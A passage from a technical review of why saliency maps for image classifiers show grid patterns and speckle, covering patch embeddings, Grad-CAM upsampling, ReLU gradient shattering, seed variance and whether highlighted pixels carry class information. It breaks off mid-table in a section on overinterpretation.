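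The DAVE method therefore needs another step to suppress the grid. It makes 50 noisy copies of the image and gives each a random flip, a random rotation of up to 20 degrees and a random shift of up to 10% of the image's width or height. For each copy, it runs a backward pass that treats the attention weights, normalisation factors and activation gates as constants, then reverses the flip, rotation and shift on the resulting map. It averages the maps and multiplies the average by the original image. The patch grid is fixed to the network's input frame, so reversing a shift moves the grid while the object returns to its place. On a 224-pixel image, the shifts reach 22 pixels in either direction, more than the width of a patch, which spreads the grid lines over every possible offset.

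To test the maps, Wróbel and colleagues built 500 composite images, each a 2-by-2 grid of photographs from different classes. The score is the percentage of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the class being explained, so a uniform map would score 25%. DeiT and DeiT-III are vision transformers with improved training recipes, and DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels.

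| Model | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Best of six other methods | DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 32.7 | 34.3 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 30.3 | 30.2 | 55.5 | 63.5 |
| DeiT-III-B/16 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 53.8 | 65.8 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

On ordinary photographs, DAVE put a larger share of its positive attribution inside the box around the object than any competing method did on three models, by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points. On ViT-B/16, its share was 78.6%, compared with 80.8% for the best competitor. When pixels were deleted in order, starting with the ones each map ranked lowest, the class probability on ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III stayed steadier with DAVE's ranking than with any other.

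None of these scores measures the grid. DAVE also differs from gradient times input in several ways, and Wróbel and colleagues illustrate the effect of its separate steps with pictures. The gains show that the whole procedure locates objects better, but they don't establish that removing the grid is the reason.

The results for B-cos transformers, which are designed so that their own weights serve as an explanation, provide more evidence about the patch embedding. One version has a convolutional stem, a few convolution layers that process the image before the transformer does. Its built-in explanations scored 87.7% on the composite images, compared with 79.7% for the version without a stem. DAVE added 0.8 points with the stem and 4.3 without it. We would expect this if the patch embedding produces some of the clutter, although the version with the stem also had less room to improve.

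*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) lists early convolutions, overlapping patches and attention windows that shift between layers among the designs that reduce local artefacts. It studies how a transformer's predictions change when the image moves relative to the patch grid, not saliency maps. But overlapping patches should also reduce artefacts in the gradient, because pixels on either side of a patch border then contribute to some of the same tokens.

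### Squares from enlargement

Grad-CAM does not compute gradients for individual pixels. With a total stride of 32, its map of a 224-by-224-pixel image has only 7 by 7 cells, and software enlarges each cell to 32 by 32 pixels.

If two neighbouring cells have the values 0.2 and 0.8, copying each value across its cell produces hard-edged squares with a jump of 0.6 between them. Bilinear interpolation instead spreads the rise over 32 pixels, at about 0.019 per pixel. This softens the squares, but the map still has only 49 independent values.

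*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) examined these squares in a benchmark of convolutional networks and transformers. One possible cause was the Swin transformer's shifted windows. Swin computes attention only among tokens in the same local window and moves the windows between layers. PVT-v2 and MaxViT have no shifted windows, yet their Grad-CAM maps had the same square structure or a stronger one. All three networks end in a 7-by-7 feature map. The squares also looked the same in Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the same feature maps differently.

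This is good evidence that enlargement, not shifted windows, causes the squares. PVT-v2 is the cleaner comparison because it uses no local windows for attention, while MaxViT computes some of its attention inside fixed local blocks. PVT-v2 saves computation by shrinking part of the attention input instead.

Nishankar and colleagues saw a finer texture in Swin's input gradients, aligned with the attention windows. This would make sense if the windows channel gradient flow. They describe the pattern as a qualitative observation and did not measure it.

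On a plain vision transformer, the squares in a Grad-CAM map can line up with those in an input-gradient map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Grad-CAM software puts the patch tokens back into their grid, which has 14 by 14 cells for ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels. Each Grad-CAM cell then covers exactly one 16-pixel patch, so you can't tell the two maps apart by the spacing of their squares.

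| Map | Network, 224-pixel image | Width of a square | Inside a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | ViT-B/16 | 16 pixels | Mixture of embedding filters |
| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 16 pixels | One value, enlarged |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S | 32 pixels | One value, enlarged |

The brightness of the cells also depends on how Grad-CAM is applied to the transformer. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible versions for a single ViT-B/16, which differ in the layer used, the tensor taken from it and how that tensor is weighted. Maps from the final layer can be almost blank, because the classifier receives only the class token and so the patch tokens there get no gradient. Of the 175 papers that Wall and colleagues audited, 58% cited only Grad-CAM methods designed for convolutional networks.

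### How the maps compare across architectures

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers 13 attribution methods and eight networks (a ResNet-50 and seven transformers or hybrids). They used the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, which has a hand-drawn outline for each object, and scored faithfulness, localisation, robustness, concentration and computing time. AttnLRP and attention rollout need particular kinds of attention, so they ran only on ViT-B/16.

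Methods that located objects well on one network often located them poorly on another. The average correlation between the methods' rankings on two networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

Checking only whether Grad-CAM's brightest point falls inside the box around the object can make its coarse maps look more accurate than they are. On Swin-B and MaxViT-S, the point fell inside the box on almost every image, but these boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point would often fall inside them too. Measured against the object's exact outline, only 51% of the attribution on Swin-B and 60% on MaxViT-S lay on the object, compared with 18% for a random map. A cell 32 pixels wide cannot follow an outline closely. Cell size is not the only limit, because EfficientViT-B2 also ends in a 7-by-7 map, yet Grad-CAM put just 27% of its attribution on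 the object. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the model's different form of attention, which spreads the features more evenly over the image.

In the benchmark, the plain input gradient placed 44% of its absolute value on the object with ResNet-50, but 30% with ViT-B/16 and 28 to 32% with Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. The map was also less stable with ViT-B/16, where its largest change under slight changes to the image scored 2.69, compared with 0.77 for ResNet-50. Patch grids may contribute to these differences, but the benchmark did not isolate their effect. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size may matter as well as architecture.

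VarGrad, which maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had an instability score of 73.5 on Swin-B and 0.86 on PVT-v2. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that a few extreme images dominate the Swin-B average. They hypothesise that Swin-B is unstable because noise pushes tokens across window borders, but added noise can't move a token to another window because it changes the token's values and not its position.

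The benchmark's faithfulness correlation, which compares attribution values with the change in output when pixels are altered, could not distinguish between the methods. Their average scores ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for individual images typically varied by about 0.23.

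## Where does irregular speckle come from?

Much irregular speckle seems to come from taking the derivative, which magnifies small, rapid changes in a network's output. ReLU networks have many such changes, and randomness in training helps determine where in the map they appear. Max pooling adds some irregularity too, because its routing depends on the image. Strides and patch sizes alone can't explain speckle, since it has no fixed period.

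### Differentiation amplifies fine detail

Suppose that a pixel's brightness $x$, from 0 for black to 1 for white, affects a class score through two sine waves of equal height:

$$h(x) = 0.01\sin(2\pi x) + 0.01\sin(2\pi \cdot 20x).$$

The slow wave completes one cycle between black and white, and the fast wave completes 20. Neither can raise or lower the score by more than 0.01. The derivative is

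$$h'(x) \approx 0.063\cos(2\pi x) + 1.26\cos(2\pi \cdot 20x),$$

so the fast wave is 20 times as strong as the slow one in the gradient.

Let $\hat f(\omega)$ be the strength of the wave with frequency $\omega$ in the Fourier transform of a function $f$. Differentiating $f$ multiplies each $\hat f(\omega)$ by $2\pi i\omega$. Because the size of this factor grows with frequency, differentiation is a high-pass filter.

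Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, built an analysis of attribution methods on this fact. They prove that the gradient is a high-pass filter and that averaging over randomly altered copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, is a low-pass filter. For squared gradients averaged over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, the two effects give each frequency the weight

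$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}.$$

This weight is largest in a band of frequencies that moves lower as $\sigma$ grows. Without noise, the exponential factor is 1, and high frequencies can dominate. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest this as a reason plain gradient maps look scattered.

The noise level can also change which pixel looks more important. Take two pixels that contribute equally to the output, one through a wave of frequency 1 and the other through a wave of frequency 5. Without noise their weights are 1 and 25. With $\sigma = 0.05$ they are about 0.82 and 0.18, so the order reverses.

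The multiplication by frequency is a standard property of the Fourier transform, but applying the full analysis to a network also requires assuming that the network responds linearly to a spread of inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this a strong assumption and justify it only close to the image in question. Their experiments mostly test how to design a smoothing method. For example, squaring the gradients in SmoothGrad improved its deletion score on ImageNet from 0.179 to 0.157. This score tracks the output as pixels are removed in order of importance, and lower is better. The result fits the theory but provides little evidence about the origin of speckle.

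The frequencies here describe variation with a pixel's brightness, not variation across the image. But rapid changes with brightness can still produce rapid changes between neighbouring pixels in the map. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.5000 and 0.5125, and each affects the score through $h$. The slow wave adds about −0.06 to both derivatives, while the fast wave adds 1.26 to the first and 0 to the second. As a result, the first pixel is bright in the map and the second is nearly black, even though they look the same in the photograph.

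### Jumps between linear pieces

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. For any given image, some of its ReLUs are active and the others output zero. While the same ReLUs stay active, the logit is a linear function of the pixels and the gradient is constant. When a ReLU switches on or off, the gradient can jump.

The one-pixel score $S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ has slope 0 below 0.3, 2 between 0.3 and 0.5, and −1 above 0.5. Brightening the pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score only from 0.38 to 0.39 but changes the gradient from 2 to −1. A jump like this has Fourier components at every frequency, and their strength falls off slowly as frequency increases.

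Deep networks can have enormous numbers of these linear pieces. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied the effect on the gradient in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They used networks with random weights, a single number as input and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from one input to the next, but with 24 it looked like white noise.

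Their theorem explains the loss of correlation by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through active ReLUs, and each path contributes the product of its weights. If half of the ReLUs in each layer are active for each of two inputs and a quarter are active for both, then half of the ReLUs active for one input are also active for the other. After $L$ layers, the inputs therefore share only $1/2^L$ of their active paths. Because the weights are random with mean zero, only shared paths create correlation, so the correlation also falls to $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 after ten layers.

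Skip connections, the shortcut paths of a residual network, slow this decay in correlation. Without batch normalisation, which rescales the network's activations, the correlation after $L$ layers is $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.06 for ten layers. With batch normalisation, it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. Balduzzi and colleagues also found that gradients became noisier with depth in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and that skip connections reduced the effect.

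This theorem describes the correlation between gradients at different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels of one map. But a convolutional network applies the same weights to overlapping windows, which act as slightly different inputs. If different ReLUs are active in neighbouring windows, neighbouring pixels could receive nearly unrelated gradients. This is a plausible link to speckle, but Balduzzi and colleagues did not test it. Their analysis applies to untrained networks, and they expected training to reduce the shattering.

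### From a sharp function to a speckled map

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) links the speckle in a saliency map to the high frequencies in the network itself. According to its main theorem, the fine detail in a map fades with increasing spatial frequency at a rate set by how fast the network's own high frequencies fade. A network whose output changes sharply with pixel values should therefore have a more speckled gradient.

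The proof replaces the trained network with a weighted sum of similarity functions, or kernels, one for each training image. Earlier theory suggests that the right kernel for a ReLU network resembles $e^{-|d|}$, where $d$ is the difference between the image being explained and the training image. This kernel has a sharp peak at $d=0$. If $d$ is −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 along a row of four pixels, the kernel's derivatives are 0.97, 0.99, −0.99 and −0.97, with a jump between the second and third pixels. For the smooth kernel $e^{-d^2}$, the derivatives are 0.06, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.06. The jump occurs where the brightness curves of the two images cross, so a large training set produces many jumps.

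The theorem's proof simplifies the problem by using one training image and a straight-line approximation near one crossing. It also assumes that brightness varies smoothly across both images, which excludes edges. Additional crossings add detail without changing how quickly that detail fades, so the theorem doesn't predict how much speckle a map will have.

The experiments are more direct. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained small convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function. They replaced the ReLU with softplus,

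$$\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta z}),$$

which rounds off the ReLU's corner and approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. When $z$ moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of softplus with $\beta = 0.9$ moves from 0.48 to 0.52.

They measured fine detail by expected frequency, their term for the map's average spatial frequency. It rose with the softplus parameter $\beta$ on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), on CIFAR-10 and on two image sizes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ten training runs per dataset. On Imagenette it was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for softplus with $\beta = 0.9$, in the paper's units. Like the spectral slope that Muzellec and colleagues used, this measure is affected by a fine grid as well as by speckle. But the networks in each comparison had the same strides, so the difference must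 come from the activation function and what the network learned with it.

To make the comparison fair, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed accuracy, which was only 60% on Imagenette. Without this limit, the trend was less clear and the smoother networks were less accurate. The result also did not hold for a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, where the ReLU version had a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than the version with the smoother GELU activation (0.248).

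Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth made little difference to the fine detail of saliency maps from small, trained convolutional networks. Depth mattered greatly for Balduzzi and colleagues, but they measured how gradients correlate between inputs, mainly in untrained networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that skip connections slightly increased fine detail and that batch normalisation strongly increased it. They leave open how to reconcile the effect of skip connections with the earlier finding that such connections make the gradient less noisy.

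Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) changed the learned function in another way in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on skin-lesion photographs that an algorithm had altered slightly to cause errors, which teaches a network to ignore small changes. The resulting gradient maps were cleaner and concentrated more on the lesion than those of a normally trained network, though noise began to return when the alterations were very large. They judged the maps by eye.

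### Smoothness and faithfulness

Attribution methods can also reduce fine detail without changing the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues treat the resulting map as the gradient of a different, smoother function. They use the change in expected frequency to estimate how far that function departs from the original, which they call the explanation gap.

| Method on Imagenette | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: frequency | Softplus: gap |
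|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The softplus network's plain gradient, with no gap, is smoother than any of the ReLU network's maps. This supports the idea that much of the fine detail is part of the function a network learns, not an error in computing its gradient.

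However, the gap is a weak measure of faithfulness, because shifting a map sideways leaves its expected frequency essentially unchanged. A map that marked entirely the wrong pixels could therefore have a gap near zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but the position of the bright pixels matters most in an explanation.

### Thirty networks, thirty maps

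Irregular speckle depends partly on randomness in training, so retraining a network on the same data can change it. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, compared 30 ResNet18 networks trained on Imagenette that differed only in their random starting weights and the random choices made during training, such as the order of the images. The networks' accuracies were similar, between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their gradient maps for the same image differed greatly. In one hand-picked example, a photograph of a golf ball, the region marked by a single network had almost no overlap with the average of the networks' maps.

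To measure the disagreement, they computed each pixel's mean gradient $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ across the networks, and then the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \mu_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}.$$

If four networks give a pixel the derivatives 3, −1, 2 and 0, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.58, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation for that pixel alone is 0.63.

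The average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the size of the part of a map that networks share divided by the size of the part that differs between them, was 0.59 for ResNet18 on Imagenette. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.59 across ResNet18, ResNet101 and VGG19 on Imagenette and CIFAR-10, so the differing part was larger than the shared part. The shared part makes up $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$ of a map's total squared size, which is about 26% at an SNR of 0.59 and 16% at 0.44. With 30 networks, maps with nothing in common would still have an SNR of about 0.18, because averaging them never cancels them completely.

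"Noise" here includes broad bright regions that move from one network to another, as well as fine speckle. Both lower the ratio. After viewing many maps in sequence, Woerl and colleagues thought that some of the variation came from networks responding to different features of the object. The rest looked like background noise, which Kim and colleagues had attributed in 2019 to irrelevant features passing through the ReLUs. The ratio also uses signed gradients, so two networks that depend on the same pixel in opposite directions count as different, even though their maps of absolute values would match.

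### Starting weights, depth and width

Woerl and colleagues next gave all the networks the same starting weights and let only the other random choices vary. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. The baseline of 0.694 differs from the main experiment's 0.59, so the comparison is valid only within this test. By the formula above, the common part grew from about 33% to 41% of the squared size. On this rough estimate, the starting weights account for 8 of the 67 percentage points of variation, or about an eighth, and other randomness in training accounts for the rest. "Initialisation noise" is therefore a slightly misleading name, although Woerl and colleagues state that they use it for both sources.

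The training recipe also mattered. With a slower, more conventional optimiser, the ratio was 0.79 instead of 0.59. Woerl and colleagues call these ratios similar because both are below 1, but the common part rises from 26% to 38%.

One study tested the effects of depth and width by training small networks on Fashion-MNIST, 20 for each design, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. The ratio rose roughly with the square root of the number of filters, as expected if many independent paths average out, and fell as layers were added. Adding ReLUs or max pooling to a linear network caused the largest drop.

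Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation can make a map less grainy, but it does not seem to make the map reproducible. The VGG19 networks on Imagenette used softplus and still scored only 0.585.

### Other attribution methods

| Method | ResNet18 on Imagenette | Range over three networks and two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.44–0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.58–0.74 |
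| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.47–0.88 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.45–0.98 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.25–0.42 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.61–1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.61–1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.82–3.17 |

LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image. SHAP estimates each image part's average effect on the output when added to different combinations of the other parts. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients, and used only 50 images for this combination and for LIME.

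SmoothGrad barely improved the agreement between networks, because averaging within one network can't remove its differences from the others. SHAP had the lowest ratios, but Woerl and colleagues do not conclude that it is a bad method. A method that describes one network precisely may show that network's peculiarities more clearly.

Grad-CAM's advantage may partly come from how agreement is measured. Grad-CAM usually ends with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so differences between networks can't fully cancel in the average. Pure Gaussian noise has a ratio near 0 when it keeps its sign, but 0.68 after a ReLU. If Woerl and colleagues included this step, the 0.82 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 is only slightly above the noise value, while the 2.36 for ResNet18 on Imagenette still shows agreement between networks. Grad-CAM's maps also have only about 4 by 4 cells on the 128-pixel Imagenette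 images.

### Averaging over networks

Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks reduces the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. With 30 networks the ratio improves 5.5-fold, from 0.59 to about 3.2, and with 50 it improves 7-fold. However, this requires training all those networks, and the average describes what networks trained this way have in common, not why a particular one made its decision.

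Averaging over seeds cannot remove a grid that all the networks share. If every network gives even-numbered pixels a gradient of 2 and odd-numbered pixels a gradient of 1, so does the average, and the grid may be easier to see once the speckle has faded. If the gradient's size alternates this way but its sign varies randomly from network to network, the grid fades in an average of signed maps but survives in an average of absolute values. Woerl and colleagues list the architecture among the influences that their averaging leaves in place, though they did not study grids.

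### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have looked at random seeds in other settings, with mixed results. The strongest disagreement appears in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), which used gradient saliency to select molecular features related to heat stress in corals. When only the seed changed, the selected sets overlapped no more than random selections would, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06. The index rose to between 0.13 and 0.30 when the starting weights stayed the same and the training samples changed. The starting weights mattered more here than in the ResNet18 experiment, perhaps because training on only thirteen samples does little to reduce their influence.

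By contrast, *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) found similar explanations across three seeds for two models of how immune receptors bind to protein fragments. These explanations came from Grad-CAM and an attention-based method, not plain input gradients.

For images, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats it as known that attribution maps vary with the seed. Its own statistics, correlations between the importance rankings of image regions, remained stable across seeds for ResNet50 and InceptionV3. Coarse summaries may therefore be reproducible even when individual pixels are not. *CASE* (2025) retrained DenseNet, another convolutional network, and found each time that its saliency maps differed clearly between classes. This could be true even if each trained network marked different pixels.

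*Initialization Noise* left vision transformers to future work. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that the seed has a strong effect in these models, but for predictions decoded from individual patches. It classifies models as aligned, inverted or unexplainable according to how those predictions behave. In one configuration, training on the same data distribution with three different seeds produced one model of each kind.

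## Does the model depend on the pixels that a grid or speckle marks?

The network's output usually responds to small changes in the marked pixels, but that doesn't mean those pixels help the network tell one class from another. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from confusing these two kinds of dependence.

### Three claims about a bright pixel

Someone who points at a bright pixel in a saliency map may be claiming that the software computed the derivative correctly, that the function is more sensitive to this pixel than to others, or that the pixel carries information about the class. If the map shows an unmodified input gradient and the software computed it correctly, the function is more sensitive to the bright pixel, at least for small enough changes, but the pixel may still carry no information about the class.

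Take a row of five pixels, the kernel (1, 1, 1) and a stride of 2:

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 + x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 + x_4).$$

With positive pixel values, the gradient is (1, 1, 2, 1, 1). Brightening $x_2$ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, twice as much as brightening any other pixel would. Suppose that $x_1$ is 0.9 in every picture of a cat and 0.1 in every picture of a dog, while the other four pixels are always 0.5. The score is 3.4 for cats and 2.6 for dogs, so a threshold of 3 classifies every picture correctly. The map is brightest at $x_2$, which is the same in every picture, and $x_1$, the only pixel that distinguishes cats from dogs, has the same gradient as $x_0$, $x_3$ and $x_4$.

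The network is still sensitive to $x_2$. If a camera fault raised $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0.8, the score for dogs would rise to 3.2 and the network would call every dog a cat. The grid therefore helps show how the network can fail, but it is misleading as an explanation of how the network recognises cats.

In ordinary photographs, the pixels that a fine grid marks should carry no more class information on average than the pixels between them, even though their gradients differ. Photographers don't align their subjects with even-numbered pixels, and random cropping during training removes any alignment. This argument fails if the images contain a regular pattern, such as compression blocks, that differs between classes.

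### A patch of noise in the corner

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested the suggestion that the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. They replaced the top-left 10 by 10 pixels of every CIFAR-10 training image, about a tenth of its 32-by-32-pixel area, with random values. A small convolutional network trained on these images reached 73.1% test accuracy, compared with 74.6% for the same design trained on the originals. Its gradient maps were consistently non-zero inside the patch across the test images.

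Kim and colleagues used the same patch in every image and added up the absolute attribution inside it. The input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and gradient times input all gave the patch a non-trivial amount, while DeepLIFT gave it much less. The box plots compare these sums between methods, but not with sums over an equally large area of real picture, so we can't tell from them whether the gradient was weaker in the patch than elsewhere.

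They conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful". Their experiment does show that a map can highlight pixels with no class information. But a non-zero derivative still describes the function correctly, since changing the patch would change the logit. To refute local sensitivity, they would have to alter the patch and find that the output stayed the same, and they report no such test.

The design also makes a non-zero gradient hard to avoid. Features computed entirely from an unchanging patch are constants, and a constant times a weight acts like a bias, so training is unlikely to shrink that weight much. The patch plays the same role as $x_2$ in the row of five pixels. The network also uses the same filters everywhere, so it can't switch them off in the corner. Going by the layer sizes that Kim and colleagues list, each value entering the dense layers can depend on up to 16 by 16 pixels,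 so most values affected by the patch also depend on the rest of the image. Filling the patch with new noise for every image would have been a harder test, because any dependence on the patch would then have added random errors to the logits during training.

Kim and colleagues themselves caution that the result does not mean all noise in saliency maps corresponds to irrelevant features.

### Do irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs?

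Their explanation is that the network doesn't filter out irrelevant features. When an irrelevant feature is positive before a ReLU, the ReLU passes it forward, and gradient can pass back along the same path.

To test this, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, ten per class. They blanked either the background or the object activations in the hidden layers, a few at a time and in random order. After each step they measured the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other nine classes. Blanking object activations affected this gap more. But when they inspected the feature maps by eye, the background looked about as active as the object, which suggested that the network keeps features regardless of their relevance.

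This plausibly explains why background gradients are not zero, but it explains less well why they are large, because an active ReLU only lets the gradient through and the weights determine its size. In Inception V4, a larger ImageNet network, Kim and colleagues saw background gradients start small in the deep layers and grow towards the input, and they attributed this growth to repeated multiplication. But gradients on the object go through the same layers, so multiplication alone can't explain why background gradients catch up with them.

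To test more directly whether the pixels the gradient ranks highest carry class information, they also replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images with a constant, starting with the highest-ranked, and trained new networks on the altered images. If the removed pixels were informative, accuracy should fall quickly. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.5568 for the gradient's ranking and 0.5562 for a random one, so the gradient was no better than chance at finding informative pixels. One reason may be that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a retrained network can make up for scattered gaps.

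### Empty blocks and useful backgrounds

A pixel can also be bright because of what appears at its position in other images. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset in which each image has a handwritten digit, which alone determines the class, in one half and a meaningless square in the other. The digit's half is chosen at random. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

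Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. In other images the digit sits where the square is now, so the network has to be sensitive to both places, even though the square in this image is uninformative. The fixed corner patch excluded this possibility. Shah and colleagues proved that feature leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer, on a simplified version of the data.

They also used four standard datasets to compare networks retrained on only the highest-ranked pixels with networks retrained on only the lowest-ranked ones. Gradient rankings from ordinary networks could fail this test badly, though the ranking from a small network passed on photographs of house numbers. Rankings from adversarially trained networks passed consistently.

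Class information needs a more precise definition, because a pixel that is useless alone can be useful in combination with others. Suppose that lighting adds a random amount $n$ to the brightness of a whole photograph. A pixel on the animal has brightness $0.5 + c + n$, where $c$ is 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and a pixel on the wall behind it has brightness $0.5 + n$. The score "animal minus wall" equals $c$, so its sign always identifies the class. Its derivatives are 1 and −1, so both pixels are equally bright in a map of absolute values. The wall pixel has no statistical association with the class, but if $n$ varies by more than 0.1 in either direction, the classifier makes mistakes without it.

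Statisticians call the wall pixel a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods which mark suppressors can't straightforwardly be used to check whether a model is correct. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, call such marks false positives and propose a method to reduce them. The marks are false positives only if the map is supposed to show which pixels are associated with the class; if it is supposed to describe the model's function, marking the wall is correct. Some background speckle could also mark suppressors, but none of these experiments measured how much.

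### Does a filtered gradient predict the output as well?

If the fine detail in a gradient describes the function, removing it should make the gradient a worse guide to the output. Muzellec, Andéol and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient strikes back*, an earlier version of *Saliency Strikes Back*, tested this with the linear approximation

$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x).$$

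They used 1,000 ImageNet images and 100 random perturbations $\varepsilon$, scaled to several sizes, and compared the predicted output with the actual one. They then repeated the test after filtering high spatial frequencies out of the gradients. The error stayed close to that of the raw gradient even with a cutoff of 10, on a scale where 224 means no filtering. This held for ResNet50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and a vision transformer.

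The 2024 version adds controls that replace the gradient with zeros, shuffled values, uniform noise or randomly placed smooth blobs. On ConvNeXt and the transformer, the controls did clearly worse than the most heavily filtered gradient. Muzellec and colleagues report a difference of an order of magnitude for zeros and shuffled values, and of at least a factor of two for the blobs. They conclude that the high frequencies are "non-informative" and can be considered noise.

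The result of such a test can depend on the direction of the perturbation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have derivatives 3 and 1, and a low-pass filter averages them to 2 and 2. If both pixels brighten by 0.1, the raw and filtered gradients both correctly predict a rise of 0.4. If the first brightens by 0.1 and the second darkens by 0.1, the output rises by 0.2, but the filtered gradient predicts no change. The filtered gradient does better in tests with smooth perturbations, and the raw gradient does better with checkerboard ones.

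The 2023 version drew its perturbations evenly from all directions, which is fair because it treats every frequency alike, but it makes the result puzzling. For a linear function, the average squared error caused by filtering is then proportional to the squared size of the part removed. If a filtered gradient had a tenth of the error of an all-zero gradient, filtering would have removed only 1% of the gradient's squared size. With half the error, it would have removed only a quarter. Both figures seem low for maps that look mostly like speckle.

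The size of the perturbation may resolve this, because the network is not linear over larger steps. The one-pixel score in the previous section combines a slow and a fast wave of equal height. Its slope at $x = 0$ is 1.32, and the slow wave contributes 0.063 of that.

| Step | Actual rise | Predicted from full slope | Predicted from slow wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.00006 |
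| 0.1 | 0.0059 | 0.13 | 0.0063 |

The fast wave is needed to predict the effect of the tiny step, but it makes the prediction for the larger step worse. If speckle comes from rapid changes like this, the raw gradient should predict better for small perturbations and the filtered one for large ones, with a range in between where they do about equally well. Speckle would then be "non-informative" only for changes above a certain size.

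The controls also leave out the most direct comparison, which would check whether the high-frequency part of the gradient predicts anything on its own. Even with that comparison, the test would only measure changes in the output, so it couldn't show whether the pixels carry class information.

### Confident decisions from scattered pixels

Work from 2025 has not settled what speckle means. Bacha and George say it is uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the method's limits. Mehrpanah and colleagues write that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. Research on overinterpretation, in which a classifier is confident about image fragments that mean nothing to people, provides evidence for their view.

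Carter, Jain and colleagues searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for a network to classify an image confidently (*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, NeurIPS 2021). On CIFAR-10, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the image, about 51 pixels, remained.

| Network | Full images | Same network, selected 5% | New network, trained on selected 5% | New network, trained on random 5% |
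|---|---|---|---|---|
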